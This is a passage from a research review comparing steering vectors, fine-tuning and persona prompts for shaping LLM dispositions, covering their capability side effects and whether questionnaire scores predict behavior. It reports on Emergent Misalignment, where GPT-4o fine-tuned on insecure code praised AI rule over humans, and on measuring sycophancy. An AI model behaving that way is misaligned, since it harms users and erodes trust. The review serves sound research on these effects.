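Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods of making a model bring a given concept into its answers, including prompting and fine-tuning. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and an AI judge rated from 0 to 2 how clearly the model brought in the concept. They also used eleven other measures to track side effects in areas such as fluency, knowledge, math, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. They expressed each loss as a share of the measure's possible range and averaged the eleven results.

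No activation steering method made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing larger side effects. For example, A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer each token, raised the concept rating in the larger model by 1.30 points but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range. Methods that calculate a vector directly from activations, such as CAA, generally had a worse trade-off than methods that learn one through training.

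The result depends little on how much weight each side effect gets. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no steering method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When they let a few measures dominate, that share was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

But prompting a model to mention a concept may be easier than prompting a lasting change in a disposition, such as willingness to cooperate. The comparison also applied all single-layer steering at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and may not be the best layer for every method.

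Some weak steering slightly raised MMLU scores. In the smaller model, reversing the direction removed these gains or turned them into losses. Unlike the IFEval gains, the MMLU gains seem to depend on what the vector represents, so even a small capability gain can be a side effect of the chosen direction.

For a within-model study, steering still has advantages that this comparison doesn't measure. Researchers can set its strength in fine steps, and the prompt doesn't describe the disposition, so the model has no description to repeat on a questionnaire.

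### Do larger models tolerate more steering?

In Wu and Henriksson's study, steering toward a trait changed answer quality by an average of .172 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Qwen3-4B and .021 in Qwen3-32B, with gpt-oss-20b in between. They used the same steering coefficient (α) in every model without adjusting for the magnitude of the activations. Qwen3-32B may therefore be less sensitive to steering, or the steering may have been weaker relative to its activations.

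In Chen and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models, neuron steering had a large effect on instruction following at every size, though its effect on reasoning shrank in the largest model. In the Gemma comparison, A-PSR's average side effect was .11 in the smaller model and .12 in the larger. Model size alone is therefore not a safe basis for choosing a steering strength, and a setting that worked in one model needs a new capability check in another.

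The type of task can matter as much as the model. Wu and Henriksson found that steering changed Qwen3-4B's scores by an average of .261 on English questions, many of which asked for interpretation, and .070 on science questions. A capability check of only factual questions could therefore miss most of the damage to an agent that has to weigh evidence and explain its decisions.

### Choosing strengths for a validation study

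Raj's rule keeps only the strongest setting within the budget. A study of whether disposition scores predict behavior needs several strengths, because it has to measure how behavior varies with the score. The following procedure adapts Raj's procedure and the one in *SteerCheck*.

1. Build the vector from questions that appear in neither the disposition test nor the downstream tasks, and vary which answer label goes with the disposition.
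2. Choose the layer using part of the disposition test. Express strength relative to the length of the activations there, and try several values in both directions, such as 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%.
3. Set the capability budget and the number of items in advance, as for any equivalence test, and include tasks that the model solves in several written steps.
4. Run every strength on the disposition test and the capability check. Keep all strengths that change the disposition score and stay within the budget. Don't use downstream results to choose among them.
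5. For each remaining strength, make random vectors that cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Run them on the disposition test, the capability check and, later, the downstream tasks.
6. Freeze the settings and repeat the disposition test and capability check with new items. Drop any setting that fails, report it, and don't replace it with an adjusted version.
7. Run the downstream tasks with the settings that are left, and check for spillover into other behaviors.

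If few settings pass, the confidence intervals can help explain why. A wide interval around zero means the test needs more items. An interval entirely below the budget means steering has damaged the model, and the researchers should try a weaker strength, another layer or another vector, and test again on new items.

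## Does fine-tuning change disposition without changing capability?

Fine-tuning can change a model's choices a lot while barely changing its scores on standard capability tests. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two opposite versions of each of four models. Of the 24 changes in capability scores, 22 were smaller than 1.2 percentage points. But the two versions of one model differed by 47 points in how accurately they interpreted indirect answers such as "I'd rather just go to bed", so whether capability stayed the same depends partly on what counts as capability.

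### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts with good answers, and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers to each prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). The following margin measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred answer:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}$$

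Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The margin starts at 0, and training increases it by reducing the loss

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}$$

The constant β determines how large the margin m must be to reach a given loss. The loss falls to about .05 when βm reaches 3. For that to happen, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's must grow by a factor of about 20 if β is 1, and about 10 trillion if β is 0.1. The second factor is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities. A high β therefore tends to keep the model closer to the original.

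DPO trains a model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, so it can succeed even if both become less probable. This is one way it can damage a model.

Most of the studies below train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of all the weights. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it with a scaling factor s:

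$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

A rank-32 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 262,000 trainable parameters, or 1.6% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Training only these parameters takes fewer computing resources, but it doesn't guarantee that capability stays the same.

### Training on the same pairs in reverse

Suppose researchers have 10,000 prompts about sharing money or work, each with a cooperative and a selfish answer. They can train one variant to prefer the cooperative answers and another to prefer the selfish ones. Both train on the same text, so if training on that text improves or damages a skill, it should do so in both.

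Swapping the answers changes the sign of m. Since m is 0 when training begins, the first step moves the two variants' weights by equal amounts in opposite directions. Later steps may not mirror each other, because equal and opposite changes to the weights can have unequal effects.

As with steering vectors, the variants also pick up any other consistent difference between the two sets of answers, such as how long or tentative they are.

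Without mirrored pairs, it's even harder to tell what a model has learned. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three models 11 characters, such as loving, sarcastic and misaligned. The preferred answers came from a different model with a description of the character in its prompt, and the rejected answers from the model being trained. The trained model could therefore pick up the other model's general style as well as the character. Maiya and colleagues report little or no effect on common capability benchmarks.

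### Thinking and Feeling variants

Liu and colleagues call their set of tests SPACE. They trained variants of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B on 12,159 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair fits the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire's "Thinking" type, which emphasizes logic and consistency, and the other fits its "Feeling" type, which emphasizes empathy and personal values. Neither type is the same as cooperativeness, although Feeling sounds closer to it.

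The mirroring may not be exact. Training stopped when the loss stopped improving, so the two variants of a model may have trained for different lengths of time.

For comparison, the researchers also gave the original models a short Thinking or Feeling prompt. The table shows the percentage of Feeling answers on 46 questionnaire items.

| Model | Original | Trained for Feeling | Trained for Thinking | Feeling prompt | Thinking prompt |
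|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.0 | 82.6 | 39.1 | 93.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.1 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 87.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8 | 56.5 | 41.3 | 95.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 58.7 | 39.1 | not reported | not reported |

All eight trained variants moved in the intended direction without a prompt, but some moved very little. One item is worth 2.2 points, so Thinking training changed Llama 3.1 8B's total by only two answers. Liu and colleagues used a β of 1, while Maiya and colleagues used 0.1. The higher β may help explain both the modest shifts and the small changes in capability.

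### Did capability hold?

The capability check used 2,000 school science questions (ARC-Easy), 2,000 yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and 1,300 school math problems (GSM8K). The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points, first for the Thinking variant and then for the Feeling variant.

| Model | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.55 / −0.15 | −2.25 / +1.65 | −0.69 / −0.85 |
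| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.20 / −0.10 | +0.30 / −0.85 | −0.54 / +0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.05 / −0.15 | +0.20 / −0.20 | +0.46 / −0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.05 / −0.85 | −0.05 / −0.40 | −0.08 / −1.15 |

Prompts reduced accuracy more than training did, with a drop of up to 5.65 points on ARC-Easy. But the prompts also changed the questionnaire scores much more, so this doesn't show that training reduces accuracy less for the same change in disposition.

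Liu and colleagues warn that small changes don't prove equivalence. Their 95% intervals rule out a loss of 1 point in 14 of the 24 cases, and a loss of 2 points in 20. The mirrored variants can differ from each other by more than either differs from the original. On BoolQ, the two variants of Llama 3.2 3B are 3.9 points apart.

The math results are hard to trust. Qwen2.5 7B scores 15.5% and Llama 3.2 3B scores 79.2%, even though the Qwen model is 9 points better on ARC-Easy and nearly 13 points better on BoolQ. A scoring or answer-format problem seems more likely than such a large weakness in math. If the test misses most correct answers, it will also miss most of any loss in math ability from fine-tuning.

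For Llama 3.2 3B, an answer counts as correct in the main results if any number in the response matches the solution, which is generous because a long response contains many numbers. Under this rule, the Thinking variant scores 78.5% and the Feeling variant 78.4%. In another set of results, which uses the last number in the response, they score 35.0% and 13.1%. The gap in math scores is therefore 0.1 or 22 points, depending on the run and the scoring rule.

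The Feeling variant's score rose to 53–56% when the researchers added either personality prompt. Both prompts also include an instruction to follow the required output format exactly, which probably explains much of the gain. Training seems to have changed how the model presents its answers, which can matter for an agent that uses software tools.

The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B is similar. In a task that asked for a one-word label, the original model gave only the label in 580 of 1,009 cases, the Thinking variant in 819 and the Feeling variant in 77.

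The largest difference in accuracy was on a task that Liu and colleagues treat as a test of disposition. The models read 32,602 indirect replies to yes-or-no questions and classified each as yes, no, a conditional yes or unclear. Llama 3.2 3B got 58.5% right, its Thinking variant 70.5% and its Feeling variant 23.6%. The Feeling variant called 72.4% of the replies unclear, compared with 2.7% for the Thinking variant.

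The Feeling variant may understand the replies as well as before but be more reluctant to commit to an interpretation. Either way, an agent that treats most hints as unclear will work less well with colleagues. Easy exam questions are poor at detecting this problem, and none of the three capability tests involves planning or using tools.

### Risk, bargaining and dialogue

Liu and colleagues tested the variants on 18 versions of tasks that require judgments or choices. Each cell below gives the percentages for the original model, the Thinking variant and the Feeling variant, in that order.

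| Choice | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the less-tested gambling machine | 74 / 84 / 31 | 21 / 38 / 3 | 49 / 58 / 40 | 34 / 37 / 31 |
| Picks the lottery with more variable payoffs | 54 / 51 / 70 | 49 / 47 / 70 | 71 / 68 / 75 | 75 / 76 / 75 |
| Asks for more information about a movie | 21 / 6 / 75 | 36 / 20 / 84 | 87 / 82 / 92 | 65 / 65 / 68 |
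| Accepts a travel proposal | 29 / 39 / 19 | 2 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 1 | 27 / 28 / 26 |
| Walks away from a sale | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 0 / 48 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

In the first task, the model has seen one payout from one machine and three from another. The Thinking and Feeling variants differ significantly in all four models on this task, in three on the lotteries and on the movie dialogues, and only in Llama 3.2 3B on the travel proposals. The significance tests measure uncertainty about the tasks but not about training, because Liu and colleagues trained with a single random seed. A second training run might not reproduce differences of a few points.

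The lottery result may partly reflect a preference for one answer label, as some steering results do. Llama 3.2 3B's Feeling variant chose the option labeled B in 91% of lotteries, compared with 58% for the original model, and B may usually have been the more variable option.

In another test, the researchers added the expected payoffs to otherwise identical lotteries. The original Llama 3.1 8B changed all of its choices, while its Thinking variant changed 82.5% and its Feeling variant 50%. Both kinds of training therefore made the model less responsive to numbers. Comparing only the two variants would make it look as if Thinking training had made the model more responsive, so a mirrored pair still needs the original model as a reference.

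Bargaining is the closest of these tasks to cooperation. The model sells an item to a simulated buyer and can accept an offer, make a counteroffer or leave. Qwen2.5 3B's Feeling variant, which was trained on empathetic answers, walked away from 48% of the sales, while its Thinking variant almost never did. We might have expected the Feeling variant to try harder to reach a deal. Leaving can be a reasonable response to a bad offer, but this result shows that we can infer little about a model's conduct from the name of its personality type.

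Many of the Feeling variants' choices are also noncommittal. The variants call replies unclear, ask for more information and avoid machines they know little about. Llama 3.2 3B's Feeling variant also chose "hold" in 92% of stock-trading decisions, up from 47%. The training pairs may have taught some of these models to be noncommittal more than to be empathetic.

### Does the questionnaire track the behavior?

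The same experiments allow a stricter test because they produce similar dispositions by training and by prompting. The table compares the Feeling and Thinking versions of each model. The first two numeric columns show differences in the percentage of Feeling answers on the questionnaire, and the last two show differences in how often the model picked the less-tested machine.

| Model | Questionnaire, training | Questionnaire, prompts | Machine choice, training | Machine choice, prompts |
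|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43 | 85 | 53 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24 | 80 | 18 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 93 | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | not reported | 34 | 30 |

Per point of questionnaire score, training changed machine choices three to seven times as much as prompts did. For Llama 3.2 3B, a prediction based on the prompt results would have been a difference of about 8 points after training, but the actual difference was 53. The score contains some information, since the model with the largest questionnaire difference after training also had the largest difference in behavior, and the model with the smallest had the smallest. But it can't be used to compare a prompted model with a trained one.

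An even clearer case is a trained variant given the opposite prompt. Its questionnaire answers mostly reflect the prompt, but its behavior still reflects its training. With a Thinking prompt, Llama 3.2 3B's Feeling variant gives 10.9% Feeling answers on the questionnaire and the original model gives 8.7%, a difference of one item. The variant labels 33% of indirect replies unclear, compared with 3% for the original. In the movie dialogues, the variant asks for more information 56% of the time, compared with 10% for the original.

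### How often training outlasts an opposing prompt

Liu and colleagues made 138 such comparisons. They counted the trained direction as retained unless the prompt moved the variant's behavior to the other side of the original model's. By this rule, it was retained in 102 cases, or 73.9%. However, those 102 include about 25 cases from their tables in which the trained variant, with or without the prompt, behaved exactly like the original. Without these cases, the share is about 68%.

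The rule for counting reversals compares a fine-tuned model that has a prompt with the original model without one, so it mixes the effects of training and prompting. With a Thinking prompt, Qwen2.5 3B's Feeling variant called 87.6% of indirect replies unclear. This counts as a reversal because the original model called 89.3% unclear without a prompt. But with the same Thinking prompt, the original model called only 81.7% unclear, so training still raised the rate, as it usually does.

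If we instead compare the trained and original models under the same prompt, the effect of training keeps its direction in 41 of the 42 comparisons on interpretation tasks. The effect often shrinks, and the prompts are only two sentences long, so a more detailed prompt might shrink it further. Still, this is good evidence that training changed something a brief instruction doesn't undo.

### BIG5-CHAT and reasoning

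Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found much larger changes in capability in an earlier study, *BIG5-CHAT*. They trained a model on Facebook posts by people with known personality scores, then used it to build 100,000 short dialogues that express high or low levels of the Big Five traits. They chose the Big Five because it has better evidence of reliability and validity than the Myers-Briggs types. The weaker evidence for Myers-Briggs is also a reason for caution about the Thinking and Feeling variants.

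They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. For DPO, the rejected answer expressed the opposite level of the same trait. The table shows the larger model's average accuracy across five areas of reasoning, with the high variant first. The original model scored 54.5%.

| Trait | Prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 54.0 / 53.7 | 60.5 / 58.9 | 54.3 / 56.0 |
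| Conscientiousness | 47.9 / 41.9 | 60.9 / 56.9 | 53.1 / 42.2 |
| Extraversion | 50.9 / 49.7 | 60.0 / 61.1 | 47.5 / 60.2 |
| Agreeableness | 53.6 / 50.5 | 60.4 / 57.2 | 49.7 / 51.3 |
| Neuroticism | 42.0 / 54.7 | 58.7 / 61.2 | 36.9 / 57.5 |

The worst case was math after DPO for neuroticism, where the high variant scored 22.1% and the low variant 62.5%, although both had trained on the same pairs. Mirrored training therefore doesn't guarantee that the variants end up equally capable.

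Li and colleagues conclude that high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion and low neuroticism improve reasoning, much as in humans. The pattern is consistent for conscientiousness and neuroticism. For agreeableness, which includes cooperation, the pattern appears with prompts and supervised fine-tuning but reverses slightly with DPO.

Supervised fine-tuning raised every variant's average score. Most of the gain came from commonsense questions, where scores rose from 53.7% to between 73% and 80%. A 70-billion-parameter model probably didn't learn that much common sense from casual dialogues. It may have learned to answer in a form the scoring program could read.

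During the tests, the trained models also received a prompt that named the trait and its level. The results therefore combine the effects of training and prompting, and the models' questionnaire answers may partly repeat the prompt. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their trained variants without a personality prompt.

### When narrow training spreads

Training on one narrow kind of misconduct can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as praising AI rule over humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions. *Nature* published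 a peer-reviewed version in 2026.

Two control datasets helped to identify the cause. Training on secure code didn't make the model hostile. Neither did training on the insecure code when users asked for it for a computer security class, so insecure code alone can't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters.

In a study of cooperation, a model trained to exploit partners in a prisoner's dilemma might also become more deceptive or hostile in general. It might then refuse a colleague's request for reasons other than low cooperativeness. Training a second copy on cooperative answers wouldn't cancel this effect, because there's no reason to expect an equal and opposite change. A better control would keep the uncooperative moves but give them an innocent explanation, such as that both players had agreed to compete.

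### Can a model describe what it has learned?

A fine-tuned model, like a steered one, has no persona text to repeat on a questionnaire, so its answers could be more informative. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tell Me About Yourself* by fine-tuning models on multiple-choice decisions in which the preferred option was always the riskier one. The training data never described this as risk-seeking, but when later asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as bold or risk-seeking. Models trained on the safer options described themselves as cautious.

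This suggests that a questionnaire can sometimes detect a disposition that a model has learned only from examples of behavior, but the answers may not measure that disposition accurately. The questionnaire total for Llama 3.1 8B's Thinking variant differed from the original model's by two answers, but the variant picked the less-tested machine nearly twice as often.

Some training methods make self-reports useless as independent evidence. After DPO, Maiya and colleagues train each model on 12,000 texts in which it writes about its own character or talks to another copy of itself. One Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote a biography that explained its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". After training on such texts, a model may describe its character correctly because it has learned the description.

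To avoid relying on self-reports, the researchers asked each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it in its answer without naming it. Another model then judged which trait the answer showed. The researchers used 25,000 of these choices to rank about 150 traits. The average rank correlation between the three models' preferences rose from .44 before training to .87 after the models learned the same characters. Training can therefore give different models similar dispositions, as measured by a judge model, though most of these traits concern how a model talks.

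### Prompts, vectors and training compared

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to raise each of the Big Five traits: prompts with examples, supervised fine-tuning with adapters, and steering vectors. A classifier rated from 0 to 1 how well the models expressed each trait. The capability tests were MMLU and GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. The table averages the changes over the five traits, except in the agreeableness column.

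| Model and method | Trait rating | Agreeableness rating | MMLU (points) | GAIA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, prompts | +.69 | +.50 | −7 | +8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning | +.74 | +.97 | −7 | −6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, steering | +.39 | +.44 | −26 | −7 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompts | +.65 | +.32 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning | +.75 | +.95 | −1 | +2 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduces capability more than prompting does. Their results support this for GAIA in the smaller model, but not for MMLU or for the larger model. Fine-tuning was by far the best way to raise agreeableness, but the classifier and the fine-tuned models used the same dataset, which may have raised the fine-tuned models' ratings. The study included no models fine-tuned to score low on a trait, so the changes in capability could come from the trait or from training in general.

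Prompts did best in a broader comparison by Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. When they tried to give Llama 3.1 8B a particular emotion, an AI judge recognized it in 87% of open-ended answers with the best prompt, 75% with a steering vector at two middle layers, 74% with supervised fine-tuning and 58% with DPO. Researchers can also adjust the strength of fine-tuning by changing the number of training steps. More steps of supervised fine-tuning strengthened the emotion fairly smoothly, but more steps of DPO had unpredictable effects.

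For extraversion, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that both kinds of training shifted questionnaire scores strongly but affected answers to realistic situations and writing style less. In Liu and colleagues' Thinking and Feeling experiments, DPO had smaller effects than prompts on questionnaire scores and often larger ones on behavior. The training data may explain the contradiction. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained on statements that reflect the presence or absence of a trait, which resemble questionnaire items, while Liu and colleagues trained on answers to varied requests. A variant trained on questionnaire-like statements can score well on a questionnaire just by learning which statements to endorse.

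Steering can bring out personality traits as strongly as prompts do, but it often produces less coherent text. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared the two methods on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, an AI judge rated trait expression at 90.8 out of 100 with steering and 87.9 with prompts. Across all the behaviors, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompts. The steering figure averages over a wide range of strengths, and coherence fell steadily as strength increased, so a carefully chosen strength should do better.

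The methods also differ in how well their effects persist under other instructions. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that personality descriptions in a prompt consistently overrode steering vectors. Maiya and colleagues report that their trained characters withstood adversarial prompts better than characters created by prompts or steering. *The Personality Illusion* found that a persona prompt can change a model's self-reported traits with little or inconsistent effect on its behavior. Fine-tuning is therefore the most promising way to produce a lasting disposition in an agent that will receive many other instructions, but it needs at least as thorough a capability check as the other methods.

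## Do questionnaire scores predict behavior when a persona changes them?

A persona prompt can greatly change a model's questionnaire scores but barely change its behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Pengrui Han and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be agreeable. The models' agreeableness scores rose sharply, but the persona had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion. Other studies have found personas that do change models' choices, most reliably when the persona's wording describes the choice itself.

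Researchers give models personality questionnaires partly because the scores predict life outcomes in people. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-term studies in which Big Five scores predicted mortality, divorce and occupational attainment. But even in people, they only weakly predict any single behavior. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, the correlation rarely exceeds .20, or 4% of the variance.

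### Twelve models without trait personas

Han and colleagues began with models that had no trait persona. The 12 instruction-tuned models ranged from Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each answered a Big Five questionnaire and one about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The researchers then measured five behaviors in separate conversations:

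- Risk-taking is how many of 32 cards the model chooses to turn over when good cards earn points and a bad card costs points and ends the game.
- Stereotyping is how the model matches words such as "peace" and "violence" to social groups.
- Overconfidence is how far the model's confidence in its factual answers exceeds its accuracy.
- Inconsistency is how much that confidence changes when the model reviews the same answer.
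- Sycophancy is how often the model reverses its answer to a moral dilemma after the user disagrees.

About 24% of the associations between traits and behaviors were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The 24% is well above the 5% expected by chance, so the scores had some relation to behavior, but predictions of its direction based on human research failed. A reversed association could still be useful if it were the same in every model, but some differed between models. Higher agreeableness went with significantly less sycophancy in the six small models (a coefficient of −10.5) and significantly more in the six large ones (+6.6).

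Only Qwen3-235B's result was clearly better than chance. Its associations had the expected direction in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for GPT-4o, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. This result may not extend to other questions. When Kocielnik and colleagues asked a Qwen model of the same size about its intentions, the answers correlated .72 with its behavior in the same conversation and −.14 with its behavior in a separate one.

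In this part of the study, only the temperature (which sets how random the answers are), the random seed and three nearly empty system prompts differed within each model. The scores therefore varied little, and much of that variation was probably noise. A narrow range of scores also weakens correlations, even when a test is good. Giving a model different personas avoids this problem by deliberately changing its scores.

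### The agreeable and disciplined personas

For the second part, the researchers paired each of two traits with a behavior. They measured sycophancy for an agreeable persona, with words such as "supportive" and "compassionate", and the number of cards turned over for a self-regulated persona, with words such as "disciplined" and "goal-oriented". Each persona came in three prompting styles from earlier research, with three sets of words per style.

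Han and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether a run had the persona or a default prompt, which reverses the usual approach of predicting behavior from the persona. One analysis used the six questionnaire scores as predictors, and the other used only the behavior. Both also controlled for the model, the temperature and variations in the prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in a predictor with coefficient β multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e<sup>β</sup>. A coefficient of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, and a coefficient of 0 means that the predictor doesn't help predict whether the persona was present.

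| Persona | Predictor | Coefficient across the three prompting styles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Agreeableness score | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-regulation score | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Conscientiousness score | 4.2 to 4.8 |
| Self-regulated | Cards turned over | −0.14 to 0.20 |

Someone could almost always tell from the questionnaire alone whether a model had the agreeable persona, but could do little better than guess from how often the model gave in to the user.

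The reversed regression is a reasonable test of whether there is any link, because behavior that a persona has changed is evidence of that persona. But it doesn't estimate how much the behavior changed. It also pools all 12 models, so the effects could cancel if the agreeable persona made some models more sycophantic and others less. This is a real possibility because small and large models showed opposite associations. The link with sycophancy was also significant (p < .001) with at least one prompting style. A coefficient of .32 means a difference of at most about a third of a standard deviation, which is small but might matter in a model used by millions of people.

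The self-regulation persona also seems to have raised conscientiousness more than it raised self-regulation. The comparison isn't exact, because each coefficient holds the other five scores constant. Still, "disciplined" and "organized" are standard descriptions of a conscientious person, so this persona arguably tests conscientiousness rather than self-regulation.

### Why these personas might have had little effect

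The agreeable persona couldn't raise the agreeableness score much because instruction-tuned models already describe themselves as agreeable. The GPT-4.1 results showed that prompts can lower this score much further than they can raise it. A disagreeable persona might have changed sycophancy more, but the study didn't include one.

The card game also gives a disposition little chance to affect the choice, because its prompt tells the model to maximize its total points and gives the number and value of the cards. Suppose 29 good cards earn 10 points each and 3 bad cards lose 50 each. Turning over another card is worthwhile only while more than 15 good cards remain, since 15 × 10 = 3 × 50. The best plan is therefore to turn over 14 or 15 cards, and disciplined and impulsive players who follow the instruction should choose the same number. If a model chooses 25, it may be reckless, or it may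 have made an arithmetic mistake.

It is also not obvious that a disciplined model should turn over fewer cards. Self-regulation reduces risk-taking in people who would otherwise act on impulse, but a model that usually stops after five cards would need to turn over more to reach its goal. The findings in humans can also be unclear. Han and colleagues treat the relation between neuroticism and risk-taking as unsettled. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites studies that link higher neuroticism to less risk-taking and describes the evidence on conscientiousness as complex.

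The study shows that a large change in a score can come with almost no change in a behavior that psychologists would expect to change with it. It covered only two pairs of traits and behaviors, and no reasoning models, so it can't show that personas in general fail to change behavior. The researchers also did not test whether differences in score among the persona runs predicted differences in behavior, which would be a more direct test of the questionnaire.

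### Personas that changed choices in the wrong direction

In an earlier study, *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) found large changes in behavior, but often not the ones that human research predicts. They used the nine-level adjective method of Serapio-García and colleagues and confirmed with a questionnaire that the models' scores followed the prompts. They then tested seven models in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

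In people, agreeableness and openness are both associated with accepting unfair offers. More agreeable personas accepted more of these offers, but more open personas accepted fewer in all seven models. The effect rose steadily with the level of the trait only in GPT-4. Moving a persona from level 5 to level 7 could therefore raise its questionnaire score but make it play less agreeably.

The researchers also had three models go through Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in writing. In the experiment, an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. The table shows the average shock level at which the teacher stopped, so higher numbers mean more obedience.

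| Model | No persona | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

More agreeable people gave stronger shocks in a human version of the experiment, perhaps because they found it harder to defy the experimenter. In the models, the agreeable teachers stopped earlier and often apologized to the learner. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a sign of whether the character was good or evil. Conscientiousness, which also correlates with obedience in people, made no significant difference in the models.

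The researchers count the agreeableness result as a failure, which it is if the aim is to simulate people. Predicting what a model will do doesn't require the direction to match the one found in people. A lower agreeableness score went with more shocks in all three models, so a researcher who had seen this in two of them could have predicted the direction in the third. But the persona's name would have predicted it just as well. The models were also narrating a character called "The Teacher" in the third person, and they may behave differently as agents.

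### What makes a persona change behavior

The successful and unsuccessful personas differ most clearly in their wording. Okada and colleagues used personas that mention risk, and these greatly changed the risk-taking of Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that Han and colleagues tested. On Okada and colleagues' nine-step scale of locations, agents playing alone chose an average of 3.1 with the "averse" persona, 4.5 with the "neutral" one and 7.2 with the "risky" one. The "risky" persona includes the words "you lean toward the bolder option".

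A small pilot with ten agents per level compared three ways to write such personas. Statements of intention and direct labels, such as "moderately risk-tolerant person", both moved the average risk score from 0 to about 1.35. Big Five statements moved it less, from 0.07 to 0.92. All three also changed how the agents learned. So broad traits can change risky choices too, at least in a game that lasts 120 rounds and doesn't disclose the odds.

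*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) tests the effect of wording directly. Three models with ten personas played text games about a disease outbreak, an IT failure and a murder. The games had the same actions and rules and differed only in story. Personas had similar effects across stories when their descriptions contained words that corresponded to actions in the game. Removing those words from one such persona made its effect 95% less consistent. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behavior as the persona.

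In tests of conformity, it can be hard to separate the effect of a trait from the effect of an instruction. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, adapted Solomon Asch's experiment, in which several people give the same wrong answer to an easy question about lines before the participant answers. Llama 3.3 70B went along with the group 0.4% of the time without a persona and 46.2% of the time with a persona that "values group harmony highly". But the prompt also described the task as a replication of Asch's experiment. When Bose used strings of invented symbols instead of lines, the rate under the same persona fell to 3.8%. The model may have been reproducing a result from its training data, and the persona's wording comes close to an instruction to conform.

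When a persona describes the behavior, a questionnaire score adds nothing to the prediction. A score would be most useful for predicting behavior that the persona doesn't mention, but the evidence that it can do so is weakest there.

A persona that makes a model behave like people may not make it answer questionnaires like them. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tried to reproduce a study in which people gave less fake information to a website that linked to a privacy policy. Agents with general privacy personas gave fake information at least 99 times out of 100, with or without the link. Agents with personas written for the scenario gave it 100 times out of 100 without the link and 21 times with it, close to the human result. However, wordings that improved the match on behavior often worsened the match on attitudes.

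### Does a stronger or more direct manipulation help?

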